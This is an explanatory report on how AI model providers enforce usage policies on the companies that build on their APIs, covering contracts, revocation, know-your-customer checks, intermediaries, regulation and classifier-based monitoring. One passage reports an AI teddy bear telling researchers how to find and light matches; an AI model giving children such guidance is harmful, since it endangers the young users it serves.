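# Revoking API access: how AI model providers police the companies that build on their models

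## Who builds on AI models, and what the provider can switch off

Companies that sell access to AI models enforce their rules on the businesses that build on them mainly by revoking API access. A *provider*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs large models on servers it controls and sells access to other companies. Those companies connect through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. An *integrator* is a business or developer that uses this access to build a product, such as a tutoring app, a talking toy, a coding tool or the chat window on a shop's website. The *end user* is the person who uses the product, who usually has no account with the provider and may never learn which provider it is.

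Each provider publishes a *usage policy*, a list of forbidden and restricted uses, and binds integrators to it by contract. When an integrator's product breaks the policy, the provider can end its access temporarily (*suspension*) or permanently (*termination*). Both count as *revocation*. Revoking access is technically trivial, but it is hard to know who the customer is, notice the violation, work out whether the integrator or one of its end users caused it, and decide how much of a business to stop. All of these tasks depend on what the provider can see and what it has reserved the right to do.

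### One request, there and back

Suppose a twelve-year-old types a question about fractions into a homework app. The app sends the question to the integrator's server, which adds the integrator's standing instructions for the model (the *system prompt*), and often the earlier conversation, then forwards everything to the provider. In OpenAI's sample code for developers, a request needs only the name of a model, the input text, and a secret API key that identifies the paying account. The integrator can add a *safety identifier*, a stable code that stands for one end user. The provider's computers check the key, run the model and send back text. The provider may also run a *classifier*, an automated model that scores requests or answers for signs of a violation, and OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer until extra checks finish. The homework app then displays the answer under its own name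 and in its own design.

Providers keep a good deal of data about the companies that use their models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) lists what the company collects from paying customers: account information, billing history, the amount of text in each prompt and response, safety-filter triggers, authentication details and IP addresses. Google also logs the prompts and responses, including system prompts and attached files, for a limited but unspecified time. It uses those logs only to find and prevent violations and to meet legal duties. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days.

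Some customers arrange for the provider to keep less of their data. OpenAI grants approved customers *zero data retention*, under which it stores no prompts or responses after processing a request, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. Buying a model through a cloud company can also limit the data the provider holds. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for its Claude models on Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data such as volume, but no customer content.

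Even a provider with full logs may not be able to tell that a user is twelve, because requests don't have to state an age. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that integrators send a safety identifier for each user. It asks them to hash the user's e-mail address or user number first, which turns it into a code that lets OpenAI tell that two requests came from the same person without learning who that person is. The IP address usually belongs to the integrator's server. The logs also don't include the app's screens, its app store listing, or what its advertisements promise parents. The provider can guess some of this from a system prompt that asks for a friendly tutor for ten-year-olds, or from the way children tend to write. But an integrator with something to hide can leave such hints out of the prompt.

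The end user knows just as little about the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires integrators to disclose that a consumer chatbot is an AI, but not to name Anthropic or Claude. OpenAI's practice was similar when it still approved apps one by one. When Harish asked about this on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, the reply was that an app had to make clear that no human wrote the text but did not have to mention OpenAI. A parent who finds something alarming in the homework app may therefore not know which provider to complain to.

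### Why a provider can withdraw a hosted model and not a downloaded one

The homework app sends a new request to the provider's servers for every answer. To cut the integrator off, the provider stops accepting its key, and the next request returns an error. The provider doesn't need a court order, an app update or the integrator's cooperation. Unless the integrator has a second supplier ready, the product's AI features stop working for all end users at once, including those who did nothing wrong. If the integrator sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can block one end user and leave the product running for everyone else. In either case, the provider can't withdraw answers it has already delivered.

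The maker of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as files that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Requests to these copies never pass through the maker's servers, so the maker can't refuse a user's API key or read logs of the requests. It can take down the download page or sue over a breach of the licence, but copies already downloaded will keep running.

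Providers that host their models face the same problem on a small scale with software that customers install on their own machines. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the licence for such software ends with the contract, and the customer "must permanently delete" every copy. OpenAI has to trust the customer to do so, even after cutting off its access. A provider can revoke access immediately and on its own only for models it hosts.

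### The contract behind the switch

An integrator gets the right to put a model into its product through a commercial agreement. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement lets customers build its API into their applications and offer these to end users. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such documents, dates a later revision of the agreement to 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* grant the same permission. Both companies make their usage policy part of the contract, so breaking the policy also breaks the contract. Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, applies to everyone who submits text to its models, including the end users of other companies' products.

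Those end users have signed nothing with Anthropic. Providers deal with this by holding the integrator responsible for what they do. Under the May 2025 agreement, an OpenAI customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by people who use the model through its application, and must not let them break the rules. Anthropic also holds the customer responsible for all activity under its account, though its 2024 terms for Google's cloud asked only for "reasonable efforts" to keep end users within the policy. Google makes developers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings and for what others do with the content they share.

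If a third party sues OpenAI over a customer's application, the customer must defend OpenAI and pay the damages and legal fees. This duty is exempt from the agreement's general cap on each side's liability, which is twelve months of payments. Anthropic's customers have a similar uncapped duty for claims over their users' inputs or over use that violates the policy.

Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* places the burden on the developer, who controls the product's design, its user base and the flow of content, and so is "best positioned" to deal with the risks. This is partly right. The homework company, for example, can ask users for a birth date, which Anthropic cannot do. But many developers are one or two people with no safety staff, and the arrangement does nothing when the developer is the offender. The provider then has to rely on its own detection and its power to cut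 off access.

Several clauses protect that power. OpenAI's customers may not buy, sell or transfer API keys, or resell access to their accounts. The provider uses the key to identify which company is sending a request, so it would identify the wrong company if the key changed hands. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misstate which product is sending them. It also forbids getting round a ban by opening a new account or giving a banned person access through an existing one. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required *intermediaries*, services that pass other people's requests directly to its models, to get approval first.

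All three providers forbid customers from evading safeguards. Anthropic specifically prohibits jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model drops its restrictions, unless the customer has prior authorisation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits both circumventing safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", so an outside researcher who probes a model without permission also risks losing access. Google lets developers loosen some safety settings, but applications that do so may need its review and approval. All three providers also bar customers from using their services to train competing models.

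Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or the policies, or if a security emergency makes it necessary. OpenAI's usage policy also reserves the right to withhold access whenever the company reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", even if the customer has committed no breach. Anthropic's commercial terms allow suspension when the company reasonably believes that the customer, or any single user of the customer's product, is breaking the rules. Under its usage policy, Anthropic may act if it merely suspects that someone "may have violated" the policy. Its commercial terms also permit suspension for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as a material rise in the cost of providing the service. Google's suspension clause is in a separate document, the Google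 APIs Terms of Service, which developers must also accept.

Termination is slower than suspension. For a material breach, both OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Anthropic's terms give the party in breach thirty days to fix it. Anthropic may also end the contract on thirty days' notice without stating a reason. An immediate cut-off is therefore legally a suspension, though for the customer a suspension that is never lifted differs little from termination. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer before a suspension, but may skip the warning where it reasonably needs to. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, though not necessarily in advance, and accepts no liability for profits or data that the customer loses.

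### Products for children

The three companies differ most over children. Google bars developers from using the Gemini API in products that are directed at people under 18 or that they are likely to use. OpenAI permits such products, but its May 2025 agreement forbids customers to let minors use its services without the consent of a parent or guardian. Its current usage policy also prohibits products from, among other things, showing minors graphic sexual or violent content, promoting unhealthy dieting to them, shaming their bodies, encouraging dangerous challenges and engaging them in sexual or violent roleplay. OpenAI describes its changes on children and teenagers as clarifications in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, recorded an earlier ban on building GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that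 users can share, for children under 13. The current policy has no such age limit.

Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults but lets organisations that build on its models serve children under certain conditions. In its guidelines for these organisations, Anthropic suggests age verification, content filtering, monitoring and teaching materials. It requires them to tell users that they are talking to an AI, comply with child-safety and privacy law, and state that compliance publicly. It says it will audit them periodically. If an organisation has a high violation rate and has not adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may first ask it to adopt them. If the organisation ignores the request, or its violation rate stays high, it may lose its account.

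Google's rule is the easiest to apply once Google has seen the product, since there is little doubt that a toy sold for six-year-olds breaks it. But it is no easier to enforce from API traffic, because whether minors are likely to use a product depends on how it is presented in shops, app stores and advertising, and Google doesn't receive that information with the prompts. Enforcing the permissive rules takes still more knowledge, because someone has to find out whether a parent agreed or whether the age check works. Of the three providers, only Anthropic commits in these documents to checking compliance, and it does not explain how it chooses whom to audit.

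### From approving apps to watching traffic

In OpenAI's first years as a provider, developers needed its approval before they could launch a product built on its models. *Going Live with OpenAI-Powered Apps*, a chapter of a Packt developers' handbook from that period, gives two reasons for the approval process: it helped prevent deliberate or accidental misuse, and it helped OpenAI and the developer plan for the computing load.

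The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's usage policy records how that system grew and how quickly it ended. In February 2021 the company was still ruling on individual types of product, and clarified that it did not allow tweet and Instagram post generators. On 12 March 2021 it added detailed case-by-case requirements. By November it had lists of uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed. On 9 March 2022 it reorganised the rules as "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.

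On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting developers launch their products as soon as they had submitted them, if the products complied with its policies. On the registration form, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes, and it allowed immediate launch only if developers sent end-user IDs. On 9 November the company dropped registration and announced that it would monitor for violations using automated and manual methods.

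A developer copied OpenAI's notice of the change into a forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". The notice as quoted there contains no figures to support the claim about misuse, but the logic for it is fairly good. A reviewer sees a demonstration that the applicant has prepared, and a dishonest applicant can describe a harmless app and ship another one. Monitoring covers what people actually do with the product, including after an update that no reviewer has seen, and much misuse comes from end users whose behaviour no demonstration could reveal. Review also keeps every honest applicant waiting in a queue that lengthens with each new customer, whereas the monitoring that replaced it was mostly automated, according to TechPlugged's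 *OpenAI will allow developers to include ChatGPT into their applications*.

The drawback of the change is that monitoring begins only when the product is already in people's hands. Review could stop a bad product before it reached anyone. It also showed the provider the finished product and its intended audience, which traffic does not, and gave the integrator an answer before the money was spent. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum thread about the October change, one developer welcomed the faster launch but noted that owners now carried the risk: "if they broke some rules, they will probably lose investments made so far". The developer who quoted the November notice asked whether apps that ask users to supply their own API keys had now become acceptable. The first reply was that nobody had a definitive answer, though a reviewer would have had to give one under the old system.

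The argument about delay supports the October decision, which removed the wait. It supports the November decision much less, because by then developers only had to submit two sentences and a short video to register. Registration had given OpenAI a list of which product belonged to which account, which it could have consulted when a journalist or a parent complained about an app by name. Some entries would have been false or out of date, but a false entry would at least have given OpenAI a simple ground for revoking access.

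Some prior review remains. OpenAI reserves the right to review, test or refuse apps that run inside ChatGPT, and it requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses. Anthropic runs verification programmes for customers who want looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. An ordinary homework app on OpenAI's API goes through none of these checks, and OpenAI finds out what the app is from its traffic or from someone outside, if it finds out at all.

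## Checking customers before and after they get access

OpenAI stopped asking ordinary developers to register their products in November 2022. Since then, it and Anthropic have brought back several checks on customers, each meant to address a particular concern, and governments have considered making such checks compulsory. All of them are called *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks. In banking, where the term comes from, it covers four separate duties. Under a 2016 customer due diligence rule from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, a bank must verify who its customer is, find out who owns or controls a customer that is a company, understand what the account is for, and watch afterwards for transactions that don't fit. An AI provider can check the same four things, but checking one thoroughly may tell it nothing about the other three.

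### Four checks and what each can catch

Suppose a company wants to put a model into a talking toy bear. The provider could ask about the company, its owners or the product before granting access, or it could grant access first and then read the model's output.

| Check | What the provider wants to know | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this a real person or company, and which one? | Invented companies; a banned customer returning under its own name | A genuine company with a forbidden product; a borrowed ID |
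| Ownership | Who owns or controls the company? | A subsidiary of a company the provider refuses to serve | Owners behind a shell company or a stand-in |
| Intended use | What will the customer build, and for whom? | An honest customer who hasn't read the rules | A customer who lies, or who changes the product later |
| Later behaviour | Does the traffic fit the rules and the stated use? | False statements, changed products, stolen keys, misuse by end users | Anything the traffic doesn't show, such as the packaging |

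An identity check does little to stop a genuine company from releasing a bad product. FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, traded under its own name, so checking its identity would not have stopped its Kumma teddy bear from telling researchers how to find and light matches. OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its rules on minors, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

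Ownership checks also have limits against political manipulation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used its Claude models to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. An ownership check could expose a state broadcaster, but a commercial firm hired for the same work might have valid papers and unremarkable shareholders. Anthropic would then have to find out what the firm was doing from the text it asked the model to write.

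Monitoring works better when the provider knows what the customer said it was building. A bank that knows an account belongs to a bakery can notice when large transfers start arriving from abroad. Similarly, a provider with "contract search for law firms" on file could notice a system prompt that describes a friendly bear. A provider that never asked about the product can only compare the traffic with its usage policy. By that standard, a bear character chatting about dinosaurs looks harmless, even on Google's API, where the terms forbid products for children.

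### What OpenAI and Anthropic check now

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two procedures. For *business verification*, a company gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, if asked, a tax or registration number. It may also have to submit official documents and show that the applicant has authority to act for it. OpenAI also asks for accurate information about the company's activities or its intended use of the service. OpenAI may then check business and tax registers, examine the documents and run "compliance or risk screening". For *identity verification*, an individual photographs an original government ID and, on request, takes a selfie to be matched to the ID portrait. OpenAI rejects expired cards, photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs.

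Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify several may lead to a block. This makes it harder for a banned developer to come back, because they can't get a new passport as easily as a new e-mail address. The rule is less effective against companies, which can verify again with a different employee's ID.

The larger limit is that OpenAI's checks cover only some of what it sells. It may ask for verification before a customer uses "certain products, features, models, or programs", and a customer that fails keeps the access it already had. The homework app could therefore run on a model that doesn't require verification.

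When OpenAI announced identity checks for its latest models, the research firm Forrester listed the motives it expected in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*. They included blocking malicious developers, tying each developer to a single organisation, enforcing limits on how fast customers may send requests, and protecting the models from intellectual property theft. Forrester also expected OpenAI to want to link prompts that got past its safeguards to a real name. All of these motives depend on knowing who is sending the requests, which would explain why the procedure covers ID cards in detail but products only briefly.

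Anthropic moved in the same direction on 8 June 2026, when it published a new privacy policy, effective 8 July, with wording on age and identity verification, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. A privacy policy discloses what a company may collect, so the new wording doesn't by itself require anyone to show ID.

Anthropic's rules on ownership are more definite. The company doesn't offer its models in some regions, including China, and at first a firm could avoid that restriction by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to organisations controlled from those regions, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. One reason it gave was that these firms could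 use *distillation*, training their own models on Claude's outputs, to compete with American companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that the version in force since 12 November 2026 covers any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that people or organisations there control or majority-own. Anthropic called this a clarification.

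The ownership threshold is looser than the one banks use. FinCEN's 2016 rule requires banks to identify every individual who owns 25% or more of a company. Under a majority test alone, a company with three investors from an unsupported region holding 16% each would pass, so the wording about control matters. Control is harder to establish than a shareholding, because it can rest on a side agreement or a family tie.

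To apply such a rule, the provider has to find out who owns the customer. Britain publishes a register of people with significant control over companies. The United States has no public equivalent, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from having to report their owners to the government. A provider looking into a Delaware company therefore has to ask the company or pay an investigator.

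Both providers continue to check customers after they have access. OpenAI currently looks for risky biology or chemistry activity under each safety identifier, and in serious cases it blocks the identifier from all further GPT-5 requests. It tells integrators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Integrators therefore do part of the KYC work. They have to know their users well enough to recognise one who comes back, which an app that accepts any e-mail address can't do reliably.

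A provider can also ask customers for information. Anthropic's terms for schools require customers to cooperate with its reasonable requests. This lets Anthropic learn about things that never pass through the API, such as how a school obtained parents' consent, but only if Anthropic asks about them.

### Reviewed access for sensitive work

The strictest checks are for customers who want the model to do more than it normally would. Cybersecurity is the clearest case. A program's own security team and a thief may send the same request to find a flaw in the program and write code that exploits it. A classifier that reads only the request will either obstruct the security team or help the thief. Knowing who sent the request helps the provider tell the two apart.

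OpenAI built Trusted Access for Cyber on this idea and launched it in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a whole team. Those who pass get fewer refusals when they do security work, but they still have to follow the usage policy. OpenAI (2026) has since backed wider trusted access to AI tools for cyber-defence.

The more capable a model is, the more harm the wrong person can do with access to it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. By OpenAI's definition, a suitably equipped model at that level can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended targets and work out how to attack them without human direction.

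OpenAI reviews other sensitive uses case by case. It may exempt a partner from some restrictions after assessing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exemption covers only the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions, and OpenAI may put the terms in writing. A partner that goes beyond the approved use then breaks a specific promise, which is easier to prove than a breach of a general policy.

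This kind of review checks both who the applicant is and how it intends to use the model, which should probably work better than either check alone. The provider can insist on answers because the applicant can't get what it wants without giving them. But approved accounts have looser safeguards, which makes them more valuable to steal or rent, so the provider needs to watch approved customers at least as closely as the rest.

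### A consumer group signs up as a toymaker

Ordinary developers face much less checking. For *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys* (R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich, 2 March 2026), the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, sought developer access from five AI companies. Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, gave it access with "no substantive vetting", according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, an NBC News article. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each, Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported.

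PIRG also found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on leading AI models. A seller may name a famous model when the toy runs on a cheaper one, and only the provider could check, by looking for the toy's traffic.

The sign-up test was small, with a single organisation applying to each company, but that was enough to check whether these companies ask a new developer what it is making and for whom. One unobstructed application is decent evidence that they don't. The test is weaker evidence about what happens later. A simulated bear that no child owns produces little traffic, so the fact that it kept its access is almost no evidence of whether the provider would notice a toy on sale in shops.

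Failing to ask new developers whether their product is for children reflects worst on Google, which forbids products directed at under-18s and could turn away every developer who answers yes. OpenAI would have more work to do, because it allows such products on conditions that someone would then have to verify. Some toymakers would lie, but the provider could later use the false statement to end their contracts. Honest toymakers would learn about the rule before they had manufactured anything.

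PIRG's president, Park (2026), concluded more broadly in a letter to supporters that "we can't let AI companies outsource something as important as child safety". The contracts do make customers responsible for child safety, and PIRG's result suggests that at least three providers do this without finding out who those customers are or what they are responsible for.

### Customers behind an intermediary

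Companies often get access to a model through an intermediary, but all of these checks assume that the provider's customer is the company building the product. A model router gives developers one account and one key for models from many providers, and an AI gateway passes requests through its own service. The provider then sees the intermediary as its customer. The toymaker is the intermediary's customer, and may have given it only a payment card.

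On 21 October 2026 OpenAI announced that services must get its review and approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. The rule took effect on 20 November. An application doesn't need approval just because it uses OpenAI's models to power its own features, but it must still follow the other usage policies, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) pointed out.

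Many products fall between the homework app, which is clearly exempt, and a router, which clearly isn't. A coding tool, for example, may let users choose a model from a menu and type whatever they like, while adding only a few instructions of its own. OpenAI could interpret its wording to treat this as either direct access or a feature of the application, so a cautious developer would ask OpenAI before launching.

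After approval, an intermediary must continue to apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with the problems it finds and align its enforcement with other services. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, explains that the last duty would mean a user banned from one platform should not be able to continue on another. According to the article, OpenAI imposes these duties because an intermediary can leave out safeguards that depend on systems and people around the model, such as monitoring, key management and human review. Other safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, are trained into the model and stay with it wherever it is used.

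Two platforms can enforce a shared ban only if they can tell that they are dealing with the same person. Codes made from each platform's internal user numbers won't match. Codes made from e-mail addresses would match if both platforms used the same method, but only until the user signed up with a different address. A more reliable ban would need stronger identification, such as a verified ID, and many intermediaries attract customers because they don't ask for one.

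The service b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, lets customers log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. According to Huxiu, it has more than two million users and has handled as many as 18.69 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a day. Huxiu concluded that b.ai would have to redesign itself substantially or give up OpenAI's models, because it can't easily investigate or ban people it has chosen not to identify.

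Intermediaries can cheat their own customers too. Huxiu cites an audit of the resale services known in China as transfer stations. It found that the models performed up to 47.21% worse than through OpenAI's official API and failed 45.83% of "fingerprint" tests, which check whether a model is the one advertised. An integrator that buys this way may be building on a different model from the one it tested. Some of these services charge between 5% and 30% of the official price by drawing on pools of cheap accounts.

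A reseller that relies on such a pool is unlikely to apply for approval. It was already breaking the contract, because OpenAI forbids reselling access, and the new rule gives it no further reason to stop. The rule matters more for established routers with reputations to protect, and for integrators, who can now ask a router whether OpenAI has approved it.

Huxiu suggests commercial reasons why OpenAI doesn't ban intermediaries altogether. They reach customers whom OpenAI can't easily serve, take on small and risky accounts, and can watch for distillation. Requiring approval may also protect large compliant routers, such as OpenRouter, from cheaper rivals. These motives are Huxiu's inferences, but the protective effect follows from the rule's design whatever OpenAI intended. Anthropic relies on a narrower channel of cloud companies and authorised resellers, whose customers must follow Anthropic's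 usage policy.

### Proposals to make checks compulsory

Providers choose all of these checks themselves and can drop them. Most proposals to require such checks by law have concerned companies that rent out computing power, rather than model providers.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known case for checking customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI chips to identify customers whose use exceeds a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases. The threshold would change with the technology so that it covered only developers of the most advanced models. Part of the appeal was that a company renting out chips can stop the service at any time, just as a model provider can revoke API access, while a government can't easily recover chips once they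 are sold.

The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to run a customer identification programme. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details, contact details and IP addresses, and verified the identities of foreign customers and their owners. They would also have reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. He left in place the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in 2021 at the end of his first term.

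Even a finished rule would not have covered the homework app or the talking bear. The 2021 order covers services on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". That describes a rented server, on which the customer can install anything, but not a model's API, which only lets the customer send text to a program the provider has already chosen. The Egan and Heim scheme leaves integrators out because few of them rent enough computing power to train a leading model.

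Later bills have mostly stayed focused on hardware. California's SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters check customers who bought enough capacity to train a powerful model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips over the internet. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would instead make companies that offer chatbots verify their users' ages, and would bar minors from AI companions. If a toy maker built a chatbot on a provider's model, that duty would naturally fall on the toy maker, and the provider still wouldn't have to find out that its customer makes toys.

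The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its examples of possible safety measures for the most powerful models include limiting API access to vetted users. The provider decides whether its model needs this measure.

In June 2026 the US government went further than any of these proposals, without a new statute. It asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model at first, and customers needed government clearance to use it, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that approval would be customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The Decoder traced the request to a recent executive order calling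 for voluntary review of new models, particularly for cybersecurity risks, and questioned how voluntary the review was in practice. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission at all.

Also in June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Axios described as essentially forcing them off the market. A nationality rule is very hard to apply to an API because the provider would need to know the citizenship of its customers' staff and, on a strict reading, of everyone who uses the customers' products. No provider's verification covers those end users. A provider that can't make a distinction the government requires is safest cutting off everyone.

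### What the record of banking suggests

Banks and related businesses have worked under KYC rules for decades, and researchers have tested how well they comply. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran the largest such experiment for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially and e-mailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify their clients. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents.

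The researchers varied the letters to see what changed the firms' answers. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to follow them. When a letter offered extra money for secrecy, firms asked for certified documents much less often. Firms in tax havens, where governments had been under pressure for years to clean up the trade, complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

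These firms sell companies, not bank accounts or AI models, so the percentages don't apply to banks or AI providers. But the experiment is directly relevant to the ownership check, because a barred customer would use this kind of anonymous company to get past it. It also shows that a KYC rule can be tested by applying under a false name and counting the refusals. PIRG's sign-up test did this on a small scale. A regulator, or a provider testing its own checks, could repeat the exercise every few months with different cover stories.

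Estimates of KYC's effect on crime are discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money that moves through the financial system. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) puts the effect on criminal finances below 0.1% and the cost of compliance at more than a hundred times the sums recovered. Nobody knows precisely how much criminal money there is, and seizures are a poor measure of the crimes prevented because an account was too hard to open. Still, decades of identity checks have not kept determined criminals out of banks.

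AI providers that keep logs have a large advantage over banks because they can read a customer's requests. A bank sees that 9,000 dollars moved from one account to another and has to guess why. Identity papers matter less when the provider can see what the customer does, and the banking evidence is a reason for providers to put more effort into monitoring customers after they get access than into checking passports. This applies less to customers with zero data retention, for whom providers have to rely more on checks made before access.

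### Costs to honest customers

Any ID that a company collects can leak, and a customer can't change a leaked date of birth as quickly as a developer can change a leaked API key, or at all. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had got into a contractor's systems and might have obtained ID photographs that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. A month later OpenAI reported a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, that exposed the names and e-mail addresses of some of its API customers, but no identity documents.

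Verification also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI accepts physical IDs from a list of supported countries, so a developer whose ID comes from elsewhere can't qualify. Staff can't override a result manually, and OpenAI says that "additional details about a specific decision are not available". The most common reasons for failure include ordinary mistakes, such as blurred photographs and names that don't match. Rejected customers keep their existing access, so being rejected does less harm than a ban, but the harm grows as more of the useful models require verification.

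Penalties can lead companies to turn away more legitimate customers. After regulators began to fine banks heavily for serving the wrong customers, many banks dropped whole categories of customers. A World Bank survey for the G20 in 2015 found banks closing the accounts of money transfer companies, which migrants use to send wages home. An AI provider facing similar fines might refuse a small toymaker in Shenzhen or a security researcher in Lagos rather than investigate them.

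The paperwork is hardest on the smallest developers. A large company has registration documents and someone whose job is to send them. A student with a passport and no company can pass an identity check but has nothing to submit for a business one. It would take that student a minute or two to say what the product does and whether children will use it, and answering wouldn't put a passport at risk. PIRG's researchers could have expected to be asked this too, but Google, OpenAI and xAI gave them access without seriously asking.

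## Detecting violations in API traffic

Because providers ask new integrators so little, they learn about a product mostly from the requests it later sends. Employees could read only a tiny share of those requests, so software screens them first. Classifiers score each request, other programs add up the scores and look for patterns across conversations and accounts, and people read some of the worst cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have described parts of this process. Microsoft and Amazon also sell other companies' models through their cloud services and do much of the monitoring there themselves.

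### Scoring single requests

Amazon's classifiers label each request or answer with a type of harm and a confidence level, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Google scans Gemini API traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page.

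Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, some given written instructions and others trained further for the task, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Each classifier looks for a specific kind of violation, and Anthropic can run several at once during a conversation. The report covers the consumer service Claude.ai, but real-time classifiers also run on business customers' traffic, according to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's page about its most capable models.

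OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists simpler tools. A blocklist catches forbidden words or links, and hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Both are cheap to run but miss anything nobody has catalogued yet. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which work through a case before answering. They can use context that a simple classifier would miss, but they are slower and cost more to run, so it makes sense to save them for requests that a cheaper tool has already flagged.

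OpenAI holds back its answers to some biology and cybersecurity requests for extra checks, and customers may notice when this happens. The company tells customers in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules.

Microsoft's filters check prompts and answers in real time and can block them, while its separate abuse monitoring looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a customer is violating the terms. Filter results alone don't show whether a customer is violating the terms, because a security company may trigger the filters every day without doing anything wrong, and a fraudster's requests may each pass.

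### Why a single flag proves little

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customer organisations, and 0.1% of them are violating its policy. Its detector catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and a real detector would probably be less accurate.

| | Violating | Complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
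| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. A provider that revoked access based on a flag alone would cut off more than ten complying customers for every violator. The detector is fairly accurate, but complying customers outnumber violators by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

Catching more violators would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, which would be only 9.1% even if the detector caught all 1,000. Reducing false flags would help more, but the provider would have to keep them to about 0.1% of complying customers for half of its flags to be correct.

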